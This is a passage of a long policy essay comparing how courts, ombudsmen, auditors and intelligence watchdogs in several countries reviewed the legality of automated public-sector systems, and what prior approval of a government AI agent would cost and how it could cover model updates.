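The judge, Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires, did rule on the surveillance. On 18 May 2023, in a lawsuit brought by a group of citizens, he suspended the auction five days before its rescheduled date. In his order, the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo's *Decisão-Mandado* (2023), he accepted that the technology could make policing faster and that nothing in Brazilian law forbids it outright. But he objected that the city could not know what it needed to buy until a law settled how the police could process the data and how to weigh security against fundamental rights.

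He gave several reasons why the law had to come first. One was discrimination. He cited research on 2019 arrests in Brazil that used the technology, in which 90% of those arrested were Black. That figure doesn't measure how often the software was wrong, because most of the people on the wanted lists may have been Black too, but he also cited cases of mistaken identity and foreign studies of error rates. His most original argument was that the technology in practice shifts the burden of proof on to the accused. Brazilian courts presume that official acts are legitimate, and people tend to assume that computers are neutral, so someone the system identifies as a suspect would have to overcome both presumptions.

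The suspension lasted only a few days. The city appealed, and the appeal judge, Paola Lorena, found no substantiated evidence that the cameras would worsen social and racial discrimination, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras*. The city moved the auction to 26 May, signed a contract later that year and has since started using the cameras.

In March 2022 a judge blocked the São Paulo metro's facial-recognition system because of its potential effect on fundamental rights. The appeal court lifted the block, calling the alleged risks premature and inconclusive.

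The appeal judges asked for evidence that hardly ever exists before launch, because nobody can show that a particular camera network discriminates until it has run for a while. Requiring proof of harm therefore makes early challenges very difficult. Fonseca Pires asked only whether a law governed the system. The Italian authority had asked the same question about SARI and succeeded, partly because European law requires a specific legal basis when police process biometric data. Brazil's data protection law leaves policing to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed. Fonseca Pires could cite general principles and several pending bills, but these were a weaker basis on appeal.

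### Devices the Greek police could not use

In 2019 the Greek police signed a €4 million contract with Intracom Telecom for 1,000 portable devices. An officer could use one in the street to scan a person's face or fingerprints and compare them with national, EU and international databases. The devices could also read identity documents and number plates. The police wanted to avoid taking people without papers to a station to identify them.

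The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained to the data protection authority in March 2020, and the authority opened an investigation that August. The state carried on with the purchase, and the company delivered the devices in September 2021. According to EDRi's *Greece’s AI Smart Policing system ruled unlawful after €4 million public spending*, the EU paid three quarters of the cost. (EDRi is the European network to which Homo Digitalis belongs.)

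The authority issued its decision on 31 December 2025, more than five years after the complaint. It warned the police not to activate the system, because they had no legal basis for the processing. Digital Watch's *Smart policing project halted by Greek data protection authority* explained that the rules the police cited apply only to suspects or detainees and do not cover modern biometric technology. The police had also failed to carry out the required impact assessment in time, during the pilot phase.

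The check came far too late to save taxpayers' money but mostly in time to protect people in the street, because the police had used the system only on a pilot basis (Homo Digitalis, 2026). The investigation itself seems to have been the main limit on how the police used the system. Homo Digitalis credits it with freezing the face and fingerprint functions, and in October 2024 the police decided to use only the document and number-plate scanning, for traffic fines. An investigation that stays open for years can apparently have the effect of a ban, although an authority with more staff could have given the police an answer before delivery.

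Greece also has an audit court that reviews large contracts before signature, which should have been another chance to catch the problem. Neither EDRi nor Homo Digitalis mentions such a review, and EDRi complains that there were no effective legality checks beforehand. The contract may well have been too small. The threshold for contracts with EU funding is now €5 million, and if it was the same in 2019, this €4 million contract would not have needed review. With only Greek funding, it would have been well above the €1 million threshold. Even if the court had reviewed the contract, the judges would have examined the tender, where the missing legal basis for scanning passers-by would have been easy to overlook.

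### Robodebt

The Italian and Greek authorities and the judge in São Paulo all asked whether a law covered the system they were reviewing. The watchdog that examined Robodebt while it was running did not rule on that question.

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, checks whether recipients earned more than they reported. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual totals. From 2016, an automated system divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any difference from reported income as a sign of a debt, which the person then had to disprove.

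Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system would average the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights and treat the person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. People with irregular work were the most likely to get a false debt and also the most likely to need benefits. At its busiest, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

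After a wave of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017. The report criticised the letters, the helpline and the lack of support for vulnerable people, and the department agreed to make improvements. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held, and did not address whether the law allowed the department to calculate a debt from an average.

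Others had already raised that question. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in December 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, began setting aside these debts in March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against his rulings or change the system.

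The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averages and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators, which largely explains why the Ombudsman's review was incomplete. The commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. But the office also chose to investigate the fairness of the process when it could have started with the legal question. Its report did some harm, because ministers and officials cited it in defence of the scheme. An agency can treat a watchdog's incomplete review as a clearance even if the watchdog didn't intend it as one.

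The commission's best-known proposal on automation, a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, would have given Australia a watchdog with the right technical remit. But simple arithmetic was enough to show the problem with Robodebt's use of averages. The Ombudsman needed a legal opinion and the complete file, and an audit body that examined only accuracy and ease of use might also have missed the illegality.

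### Two late findings that changed the rules

New South Wales's Ombudsman, Paul Miller, asked whether Revenue NSW's automated garnishee orders were lawful and got an answer from counsel. The office that examined Robodebt did not ask that question, although both offices started with complaints from people on low incomes about money they had lost or might lose. But Miller's finding of illegality covered the period up to March 2019, so the conduct was at least two years old when he published his report in 2021.

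Finland's tax administration had automated a large share of its assessments. After several complaints about errors, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, concluded in November 2019 that the practice lacked a sufficiently precise basis in law. The Finnish constitution makes officials personally answerable for their decisions, and it was unclear who answered for an assessment that no official had made. Sakslin also criticised how hard it was for taxpayers to find out how the software had reached its result.

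She could not order the tax administration to stop, and stopping would have been very hard because the agency could not have gone back to assessing millions of people by hand. The automation continued while the government drafted legislation. The general rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023, three and a half years after her decision. They limit such decisions to cases that human-written rules can settle and require the authority to say who is responsible.

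This was probably the best result of any late review here. The Ombudsman's criticism was advisory, but it led to a statute for the whole administration. Because Finland's system mostly worked, the delay left taxpayers unclear about their rights and, in some cases, having to spend time correcting mistakes. Three and a half more years of a system as inaccurate as Robodebt would have been a disaster.

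### What the cases add up to

| System | Who examined it | When | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEREBRO, Italy | Data protection authority | Before use | Lawful after changes to the assessment | Approved |
| SARI Real Time, Italy | Data protection authority | After development, before use | No legal basis; mass surveillance | Not activated; new decree in 2026 |
| Smart Sampa, São Paulo | City, audit court and a judge | Before the contract | Judge: a law must come first | Revived on appeal, now running |
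| Smart policing, Greece | Data protection authority | After purchase and pilot use | No legal basis; late impact assessment | Face and fingerprint functions frozen |
| Olympic Stadium, Rome | Data protection authority | After about four years of use | No adequate legal basis | Regulator called for suspension |
| Robodebt, Australia | Commonwealth Ombudsman | In the first year of large-scale use | Poor administration; legality not addressed | Ran for two and a half more years |
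| Garnishee orders, New South Wales | State Ombudsman | After years of use | Contrary to law until March 2019 | Agency changed the process |
| Tax assessment, Finland | Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman | After years of use | No sufficient legal basis | New law in 2023 |

In seven of the eight cases, an outsider eventually concluded that the agency lacked legal authority for what the system did. For Robodebt the outsider was a court, and the São Paulo ruling did not survive appeal. Reviewers could reach that conclusion by comparing a description of the system with the statute, without inspecting the model itself. This is encouraging for early review by watchdogs, since the fault they found most often is visible before launch.

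Reviews done before general use also protected people better. The authorities in Italy and Greece kept two systems from general use, at least for the functions they objected to. Watchdogs that examined systems already in use faced years of unlawful decisions, and in Finland the agency could not realistically stop making them.

Whether a decision was binding mattered less than one might expect. The São Paulo judge's binding order lasted only days. The Greek authority's warning has so far kept the scanners off, and Italy's ministry obeyed an opinion. The Greek and Italian authorities could have imposed bans, which presumably helped, but neither had to.

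The cases are less encouraging about how systems reach a watchdog. Only the two Italian consultations clearly began with the agency submitting its own plans. Most of the others followed complaints or lawsuits, so the watchdogs were largely confirming what claimants and campaigners had already noticed. None of the eight systems was a general-purpose model. It is easier to judge whether an agency may divide annual income by 26 than whether it may let a model with no written rules draft a refusal.

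### Cases that leave no record

Eight cases are too few for percentages, and they are unrepresentative because a system appears in this table only if somebody examined it and a dispute followed. Unlawful systems that nobody examined are missing, and there could be many of them. Hardly any of the systems in the New South Wales survey had been independently assessed, so nobody knows how many would fail a legal review.

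Successful early advice is also missing from the table. If a data protection officer tells a housing agency in a meeting that its plan has no legal basis, and the agency drops the plan, the only record may be an email. The Danish authorities that had to abandon systems they had already bought are a rare exception, but they are known mainly as a warning to others, and there is no list of the systems. The table therefore probably understates how much good early advice does. It could also leave out failures, such as a watchdog that raised a doubt informally and dropped it when the agency objected.

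The gap also affects the comparison between early and late reviews. Ministries that submit their plans may be more careful than those that do not, which would account for some of the better results. But Italy's interior ministry submitted SARI Real Time and CEREBRO and was also responsible for the cameras at the Olympic Stadium, so differences in care between ministries can't explain the different results there.

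Public attention also affects which cases make the list. Half involve facial recognition, which campaigners watch closely and which looks alarming in a newspaper. A tool that drafts benefit decisions attracts less attention because it has no cameras and few people know it has been used on them.

Watchdogs could fix part of this with little effort. The Finnish chancellor's office already counts the papers it reviews and the corrections it asks for. A data protection authority could do the same for prior consultation by publishing how many plans it received, how many it changed, and how many the agencies withdrew. It could leave the withdrawn systems unnamed to avoid punishing agencies for consulting it.

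## What prior approval costs in time and money

No study has measured what a legality review costs a government AI project, or how much harm it prevents. Economists have studied the costs and benefits of audits in ordinary government purchasing, which have a much longer history. The closest evidence on prior approval comes from Punjab, Pakistan, where researchers loosened auditors' control over some officials and compared the prices those officials paid with the prices others paid.

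### The Punjab experiment

Procurement officers in Punjab's schools, clinics and other public offices buy everyday goods such as pens, printer paper and light bulbs. They collect quotes, choose a supplier and take delivery, but cannot release the money. The local branch of the Accountant General's office checks the paperwork and then pays the bill. Portugal has a similar rule for mid-sized contracts. In Punjab, the clerks could keep asking for more documents while the supplier waited. Suppliers who expect to wait for months will presumably charge more or stop quoting.

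*The allocation of authority in organizations* (2020) describes an experiment that Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran with the provincial government. They randomly divided 600 procurement officers in 26 districts into four groups. Officers in the first group could spend 100,000 rupees, then about US$1,000, without the Accountant General's prior approval, and they received a fixed list of the documents that his office could lawfully demand. The second group kept the old rules but competed for bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting the best value for money. The third group had both the added autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before.

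Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% with no loss of quality. The bonuses had little effect on average.

The averages hide large differences between local auditors. Some branches of the Accountant General's office cleared bills steadily through the year, while others left many until the end of the fiscal year. The researchers used this bunching to measure how obstructive each branch was. Autonomy lowered prices most where the branch tended to delay, and the bonuses worked only where it did not. This makes sense because an officer has little to gain from bargaining harder if he cannot get the bill through, or from bypassing an auditor who is already prompt.

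The experiment is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the groups at random and the prices of goods such as pens are easy to compare. It mostly shows the cost of prior approval when the approver can delay without limit. In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary for general readers, the researchers write that in many places elaborate pre-audit "is probably doing more harm than good", and they recommend giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. One province is thin evidence for a claim about many places, and their results suggest that speeding up the slow branches might have achieved much of the same saving.

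### Audits in Chile and Indonesia

Audits after the event also have costs, because officials change their behaviour to avoid trouble. Chile's comptroller's office scores public bodies by importance, and those above a cutoff face more audits. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compares how bodies just above and just below the cutoff buy things. These bodies are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their purchasing is probably due to the audits. The paper found no sign that bodies had bunched on one side of the cutoff, which might have meant that somebody had manipulated the scores.

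The extra audits led public bodies to use fewer auctions. Competition between suppliers fell, and contracts became more likely to go to small or local firms and to firms that already had the business. An auditor would want the opposite, since an open auction is the more transparent way to buy. But an auction has more steps that can go wrong. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. The infraction rate per check was about the same or slightly lower, but an official who ran an auction had more chances to get into trouble.

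Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's auditors. Olken told a random selection of villages that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, then compared it with the villages' accounts. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Officials in the villages promised an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the abuse may have shifted to forms the auditors were less likely to object to.

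The Indonesian villages only had to know that somebody would check their roads, and the auditors did not have to approve the roads before building began. The study therefore supports outside checking, but it is better evidence for later review that is certain and well publicised than for a veto.

### Refusals and waiting times in Portugal and Italy

Portugal's Tribunal de Contas received 4,245 files for prior review in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to Jornal Económico. Of the 1,848 it decided, it approved 1,772 and refused 22 (1.2%). It also sent back 2,541 files because documents were missing or something needed explaining. The court has 30 working days to decide, but that period pauses while an agency replies, so an agency with an incomplete file can wait much longer, partly through its own fault.

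A refusal rate of 1.2% could mean that the review achieves very little, or that agencies take care because they know the court will check their contracts. The figure leaves out contracts that agencies corrected or withdrew after the court raised questions. The court includes these, along with savings on financing costs, in its estimate that it prevented €159.4 million of spending. Its most common findings concerned spending without budget cover and the choice of procedure, especially direct awards where the law required a public tender.

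The estimated saving is about 1.2% of the €13.6 billion that the court reviewed, so if waiting for the court made suppliers charge 1.2% more on average, the extra cost would cancel it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. The effect is probably much smaller than Punjab's 9%, since the Portuguese court works to a deadline and the contracts are far larger, but even a small price increase could offset the saving. The estimate may also understate the saving, since it leaves out unlawful contracts that agencies never drafted because they expected the court to refuse them.

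Italy's Corte dei conti handles far more files. Its president reported that in 2024 it examined more than 21,000 acts of central government and took about 22 days on average, against the 60 allowed. The president also argued that the review prompts ministries to correct their own mistakes. Some reviews may have taken much longer, but the average shows that binding legality review can be quick when the reviewers know the kind of document well. Magistrates have reviewed appointments and ministerial directives for generations, but nobody has that experience with AI agents.

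Italy's January reform, *Legge 07 gennaio 2026 n. 1* (2026), made the deadlines strict for contracts that go to the court under the new rules, so the court's silence both clears a contract and protects the officials responsible. The clock does not run without a break, since, as ANCE's *In Gazzetta Ufficiale la legge di riforma della Corte dei conti* (2026) explains, a request for clarification interrupts the 30 days that the court's office has to pass an act up to a panel. (ANCE is the Italian builders' association.)

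A strict deadline prevents the open-ended waiting that caused the damage in Punjab. But complicated files are the most likely to run out of time, and they would then get legal protection before anyone had finished reading them. For an AI system, it would be better to let the agency launch once the deadline passes, but without legal protection if the system later turned out to be unlawful. EU data protection law already works roughly like this, since an agency can go ahead if the authority doesn't respond, but the lack of a response does not count as approval.

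### The argument over Portugal's threshold

The Portuguese law that exempts most contracts from prior review passed with the votes of the two governing parties and the Liberal Initiative, the business magazine Executive Digest reported. The minister for state reform, Gonçalo Saraiva Matias, said it would speed up decisions, get public investment built and make those who spend public money more accountable, according to Alves. The government argues that the court will still control spending, but mostly at a later stage.

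In June the economy minister said he foresaw no problems with an exemption from prior approval up to €10 million, because projects funded by the EU recovery fund already went ahead without it and there had been no news of trouble, according to RTP's *Ministro da Economia não antevê problemas com fim do visto prévio* (2026). This is weak evidence, because fewer checks produce less news of illegality even if the amount of illegality stays the same, and an audit of a contract can take years to appear.

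The court's president, Filipa Urbano Calvão, opposed the bill. At a September hearing she warned that it would make public managers less accountable and give them only "slack" incentives to look after public money (Ralha, 2026, *Audição reforça discórdia entre Governo e Tribunal de Contas*). In October, before the vote, she said the court "cannot leave the stage", asked for the power to stop building works that break the law, and did not rule out a constitutional challenge (Alves, 2026, *Presidente do Tribunal de Contas admite recorrer ao Constitucional contra a reforma*). Calvão was defending her own institution's power, but her request would partly answer the objection about delay, because a court that can halt unlawful works needs to slow down only the projects it has doubts about.

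The average contract the court reviewed was worth more than €7 million, and a few very large ones must pull that average up. Most were therefore probably below €10 million, and contracts like these will now be exempt. The court will have much less work, but it will no longer check the medium-sized contracts that may have led to most of its corrections.

The Business Roundtable Portugal, an association of large companies, told parliament that prior approval should be exceptional and based on risk (Amado, 2026, *Visto prévio deve passar a instrumento excecional e baseado em risco*). The Tribunal de Contas already has some of the tools for choosing contracts by risk. *Using digital technology to strengthen oversight of public procurement in Portugal* (Hlacs and Wells, 2025) describes a model that the court developed with the OECD and NOVA University Lisbon to pick out contracts for audit. The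 model uses simple rules, such as flagging a high-value contract with no competition, and looks for patterns, such as one company that always wins. It also uses machine learning to find unusual activity that no rule describes. Maali suggests that software like this could read every contract, including the cheap ones that auditors never look at.

For AI systems, a risk score makes more sense than a price, but the score would need different warning signs. The housing agent is a small addition to an existing contract with an established supplier, so a model built to detect bid-rigging would probably miss it. A rule flagging any AI service added to the contracts of an agency that decides benefit claims would catch it and would be much simpler than machine learning.

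### When a review would pay for itself

Suppose the housing agency has to submit its AI agent to a watchdog with a veto, and the review takes three months. If the agency handles 200,000 claims a year and the agent saves €10 a claim in staff time and quicker decisions, the delay costs €500,000. The watchdog's own work costs another €50,000. Every system of this size would incur the total of €550,000, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

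Prior approval brings a benefit only when the system submitted is unlawful. Suppose an unlawful agent would run for two years before anybody stopped it, which is less time than Robodebt ran after the Ombudsman's first report, and that 5% of its decisions would harm somebody. It would then make 20,000 harmful decisions. If the watchdog catches half of the unlawful systems, it prevents an average of 10,000 harmful decisions per unlawful system submitted.

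Call the share of submitted systems that are unlawful *u*, and the average cost of a harmful decision *h*. This cost includes the money the applicant goes without, the appeal, and the staff time needed to put things right. The review pays for itself when

*u* × 10,000 × *h* > €550,000, or *u* × *h* > €55.

| Cost of one harmful decision | Share of systems that must be unlawful for the review to break even |
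|---|---|
| €100 | 55% |
| €550 | 10% |
| €1,100 | 5% |
| €5,500 | 1% |

Nobody knows the true share, but two figures from other kinds of review suggest a range. Finland's chancellor finds a legal fault in roughly 15% of the papers he examines. At that rate, the review would pay for itself if a harmful decision cost about €370. At Portugal's refusal rate of 1.2%, a harmful decision would have to cost about €4,600. The Finnish figure is probably too high because it includes trivial faults, and the Portuguese one is probably too low because it leaves out everything that agencies corrected first.

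Robodebt unlawfully claimed about A$4,000 from each person on average. That figure overstates the loss because much of it was a transfer that the government could later repay, but it also leaves out distress and legal bills. If a harmful decision cost €2,000, the break-even point for the review would be fewer than three unlawful systems in a hundred.

The length of the review affects the cost most. If the watchdog took 22 days, like the Italian court, the cost would fall to about €170,000, and at €550 a decision the break-even share would drop from 10% to about 3%. If the agency submitted the plan early and the watchdog read it while engineers were still testing, there might be no delay. The break-even share for the €50,000 fee alone would then be below 1%.

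Good supervision weakens the case for prior review. If a supervisor would reliably stop an unlawful agent after two months, only about 1,700 harmful decisions would occur without the review, and the watchdog would prevent about half of them. At €550 per harmful decision, a three-month review would then lose money even if every system submitted were unlawful. Whether supervisors would act that quickly and reliably is probably the main disagreement between people who want clearance and those who prefer supervision. The supervisors in the real cases took years, but none of them had the job of watching a particular system from its first day.

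The calculation slightly overstates the cost of review because it counts the delay to unlawful systems as a loss. It also leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking lawful systems. If the watchdog wrongly blocked one lawful system in twenty for a year, that would add up to €100,000 to the average cost and raise the threshold from €55 to about €65. The result also depends on the type of system. A tool that summarises meeting notes makes no decisions about anyone, so a three-month review of it would never be worth the cost, however careless its designers were.

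### What does not carry over from stationery and roads

Price was a good measure of performance in Punjab because the officers were buying goods that anybody could compare. An agency that bought a cheap, fast and unlawful AI agent would look successful by that measure. The experiment can therefore show what waiting costs, but not how much an agency loses if nobody checks whether its software is lawful.

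A slow auditor holds up a procurement officer's small purchases all year, but would hold up a benefits agent only once, at launch, though a rule that required fresh approval for every update would bring back something like the Punjab queue. Suppliers in Punjab could also charge for having to wait for their money, whereas the housing agency's cloud supplier is already being paid under the main contract. Delay would mostly burden caseworkers and the applicants who have to wait longer for a decision.

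Olken's audits deterred people who knew they were taking money. Officials who launch unlawful software more often believe it is lawful, or have never asked whether it is. The prospect of an audit might make them ask, but only if they know the auditor will check the legal basis as well as the accounts. The engineers in Indonesia could also dig up the road to inspect it, whereas an auditor who arrives two years after an AI agent's launch can examine its decisions only if the agency kept the records and the supplier can still run the same version of the model.

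Studies of purchasing will tend to understate the value of finding a software fault early, because an overpriced box of pens costs one school a little money, while software repeats a mistake in every similar case.

The Chilean result seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends more on how officials react to scrutiny than on what they buy. If a watchdog examined only systems that decide claims alone, agencies would have a reason to put a caseworker's signature on every letter. If it examined only systems that agencies had labelled high-risk, agencies would label fewer systems that way. Chile's auditors might have avoided some of the damage by checking direct contracts as thoroughly as auctions. The equivalent for benefits software would be to review any system that drafts or makes decisions on claims, whoever signs the letter.

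## Whether one approval can cover a system that keeps changing

If the housing agency's supplier replaces the model in September, an approval from March applies to software the agency no longer runs. Intelligence oversight is a good place to look for an answer, because intelligence services change their methods quickly and some countries still make them get permission first. The people under surveillance, like applicants refused by software, also rarely know enough to complain. The Netherlands has a commission that can stop an operation before it begins. France has one that examines surveillance algorithms before they run and again every few months.

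### The Dutch check before an operation starts

The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, must each ask their minister before using an intrusive power, such as hacking a computer or tapping a phone. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), an independent commission whose findings are binding. The service may start only once TIB has found the permission lawful.

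TIB applies five tests. The service must need the power, the harm must be proportionate to the aim, and a milder power must not be enough to achieve that aim. The service must also target the operation as narrowly as possible, and its request must meet the statute's formal requirements, for example by describing what a recent use of the same power produced. Judging proportionality comes close to judging the merits, and TIB has to do it in nearly 100 cases a week.

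According to its annual report, TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025, 3.8% more than the year before. It decided about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission. It found 206 requests (4.5%) unlawful, more than half of them at least partly because they were disproportionate. In almost 70% of the 206 cases, TIB later approved a revised request, for example one that would use the power in fewer instances. That left 60 requests, about one a week, that the services did not resubmit or that TIB rejected more than once. Some of these concerned people or companies that the services did not consider a threat but that might have information about someone who was.

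TIB called many of its refusals avoidable, including just over a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests. Officials had left out information or forgotten to describe a safeguard. TIB attributed this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less legal checking in house. This gives a little support to the objection that officials take less care when they know an outsider will look for mistakes.

Operations that must start within seven days can use an urgent route. The minister can give permission orally and the service can begin at once, but the service must send TIB a written request without delay. If TIB then finds the permission unlawful, the service may have to destroy everything it collected. The services used this route for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. The housing agency might need something similar for a security fix that cannot wait. If the permission for the fix were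 then found unlawful, the equivalent of destroying the data would be to redo every decision the agent had made in the meantime.

TIB has three members, two with long experience in the judiciary and one with technical expertise. In 2025 it had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of €2.15 million, or about €470 a request. The requests are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the 4,409 it approved deserved approval. But the figures show that a small body with a veto can handle the volume of requests from busy services, at least when the requests are similar.

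### Supervision once the operation is running

Since 1 July 2024, a Temporary Act has moved some of these checks from before an operation to during it. The Act mainly covers investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. The services had argued that the ordinary law made them too slow in these investigations. Under the Act, a service can add a new identifier of a target, such as a second phone number, to a running hack or tap without submitting a new request. The head of a service can also approve the preliminary exploration of a computer system. In both cases the service notifies a second watchdog, the Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD), which can order it to stop and to destroy data.

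Adding an identifier is probably the closest thing in intelligence law to a model update. The purpose and legal basis stay the same, one element changes, and a watchdog with access to the running operation decides whether the change still fits the original permission. CTIVD has that access. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it can look directly into the services' systems, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary.

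The record so far is limited, mainly because CTIVD lacked suitable offices and staff, including ten posts the government had promised in 2022. CTIVD (2025) told parliament that it began full supervision under the Act, except for one disputed power, only on 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the Act took effect. The services invoked the Act in 70 requests that year, 1.5% of TIB's total.

The ministers gave their own assessment in *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, 2025). They reported that the power to add identifiers had made operations more effective. But the services had tried it in only three requests, as a pilot, and the ministers based their conclusions about the Act's effects on interviews inside the two services. They accepted that the overall picture was incomplete. TIB (2025)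 agreed that it was too early to judge, and added that it had not seen the significant extra results from hacking that the government had intended the Act to bring.

CTIVD has not yet issued a binding order under the Act. It told parliament that milder interventions had worked, and that the services took them more seriously because it could have gone further. A dispute outside the Act, where CTIVD had no binding power, fits that explanation. CTIVD concluded that some of the services' cyber security partnerships with private companies had no legal basis, and told the heads of the services in December 2023 and the ministers in April 2024. The ministers disagreed, so CTIVD wrote to parliament in February 2025, and the services then promised policy rules for early 2026. People who prefer supervision to clearance should probably insist that the supervisor have the power to give binding orders,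 even if it seldom uses it.

The services have not used the Act's power to run automated analysis on metadata from bulk interception, meaning records about communications, without their content, collected in large quantities from cables and satellites. TIB and CTIVD disagree with the services about the scope of a provision in the ordinary intelligence law of 2017. In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), from April, the ministers called the situation worrying and reported that talks were under way. If the talks fail, the ministers could appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, but only against a binding ruling by one of the watchdogs.

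By then the disagreement had kept the power unused for 21 months without any formal refusal. An agency with an AI system could get stuck in the same way. One remedy would be to let the agency ask for a binding legal opinion before it has a system to submit, as Chilean officials can do with their comptroller.

The Act has also slowed some of TIB's work by letting ministers appeal against findings made under it. The defence minister has appealed once and won, because TIB had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data. TIB now writes out every legal element of a refusal in case of an appeal, and a few decisions have taken more than four weeks. The ministers want a statutory deadline, but TIB sees disadvantages in one.

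The Act lapses on 1 July 2028, and the government plans a new intelligence law with a single watchdog. TIB and CTIVD both want this because their work on the same operations increasingly overlaps. Portugal, by contrast, recently separated the judges who approve spending from those who audit it. That separation makes sense for a bridge, which stays as approved. When an AI system is updated, the supervisor has to decide whether the approval still covers it, and so needs to know exactly what the approver cleared and why.

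### France's surveillance algorithms

TIB mostly judges the use of a power against a target, but France's Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR) also has to examine software. Since 2015, French law has allowed the main intelligence services to use algorithms on connection data from telecom networks to look for unknown people whose behaviour suggests a threat. A unit under the prime minister runs the algorithm, so the services do not see the raw data. If the algorithm flags somebody, the service needs a second authorisation to identify them.

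The prime minister authorises each algorithm after CNCTR gives its opinion. The opinion is formally advisory, but if CNCTR objects, the algorithm cannot start until France's Council of State has ruled. The first authorisation lasts two months and each renewal lasts four. A renewal request must include the number of alerts and an analysis of their relevance.

Senator Jourda (2026), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the Senate's law committee, counted eight algorithms launched since 2017, six of them still running. Each takes about 18 months to design. CNCTR helps design them, although no law requires it to, and adjusts the settings with the engineers before the formal request arrives. That may make a later refusal awkward, but CNCTR will also understand the algorithm much better.

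In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the part of the law that let these algorithms process full web addresses, which can reveal what someone has been reading. It objected that parliament had not limited which addresses the services could use. According to the official commentary, parliament had to set these limits itself, and CNCTR's supervision could not make up for their absence.

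The government responded with a bill in April 2026. It would restore the use of web addresses in three defined situations and extend the algorithms to serious drug and arms trafficking. CNCTR would get 30 days to examine a new algorithm, or 45 if it used web addresses, instead of the previous 72 hours, a deadline it did not meet in practice. Under the existing rules, if CNCTR missed the deadline, its silence counted as an opinion and the prime minister could go ahead. The bill would instead make a new algorithm wait for the Council of State.

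Parliament argued longest about updates. The National Assembly wanted a renewal to count as a new request whenever the algorithm's settings had changed significantly. Jourda's Senate committee removed that rule because it feared that every adjustment would end up needing a new authorisation. Her example was an algorithm that looks for cyberattacks by the web addresses attackers use. Attackers change addresses, so the service has to update its list, and a 45-day wait would leave the algorithm searching for the old ones. The committee did extend the deadline for renewals from the bill's 72 hours to seven days.

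Jourda also thought the rule unnecessary, since CNCTR and the services had already worked out how to handle changes. The services tell CNCTR about every change. CNCTR only notes minor ones, such as a new phone number on a list. Larger changes need its opinion and a new authorisation from the prime minister, which can be a renewal. A change that in effect creates a new algorithm, such as a new purpose, goes through the full procedure again.

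A joint committee of the two chambers settled their differences in June, and parliament adopted the final text on 1 July. The president promulgated it on 16 August 2026, after the Constitutional Council had ruled on it, according to Journal officiel's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026). The joint committee may have kept one chamber's rule on updates or neither, but CNCTR had been sorting changes into these groups without statutory wording to guide it.

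The French practice works partly because the algorithms are simple. People write the settings in advance, so a reviewer can see what has changed from a list of the new settings. An update to a language model changes a vast number of numerical values that nobody can read that way, and the supplier's announcement is unlikely to mention housing claims, so a reviewer has to look at the results to find out what the update did.

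### Which updates need a fresh review

Suppliers change their models several times a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and suppliers have not slowed down since. An agency can often keep using an old version for a while, but the supplier eventually retires it. The agency also makes its own changes, such as to the model's instructions or the databases connected to it. A reasonable guess is six updates a year, made up of four new versions and two changes by the agency.

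For the housing agent, the French way of sorting changes might look like this.

| Change | What the watchdog does |
|---|---|
| The agent starts to handle disability claims | Full review, because a different statute applies |
| The agent may now refuse claims that caseworkers used to decide | Full review, because fewer people check its work |
| The agent starts to read applicants' bank transactions | Full review, because the agency needs a legal basis for the new data |
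| Parliament changes the rules on housing support | Fresh review of the affected rules, even if the software is the same |
| The supplier replaces the model | Review if too many results change in a test |
| The agency corrects a phone number in its letters | Notes the change |

Changes to a system's purpose, data or degree of autonomy are easy to recognise from a description. Replacing the model is harder to judge this way, because those three stay the same while every decision might come out slightly differently. The agency could keep 1,000 closed files, run the old and new versions on them and count how many outcomes differ. The watchdog could require a review if ten or more did, or 1%. Even that limit may be too loose for an agency that decides 200,000 claims a year, where 1% is 2,000 decisions.

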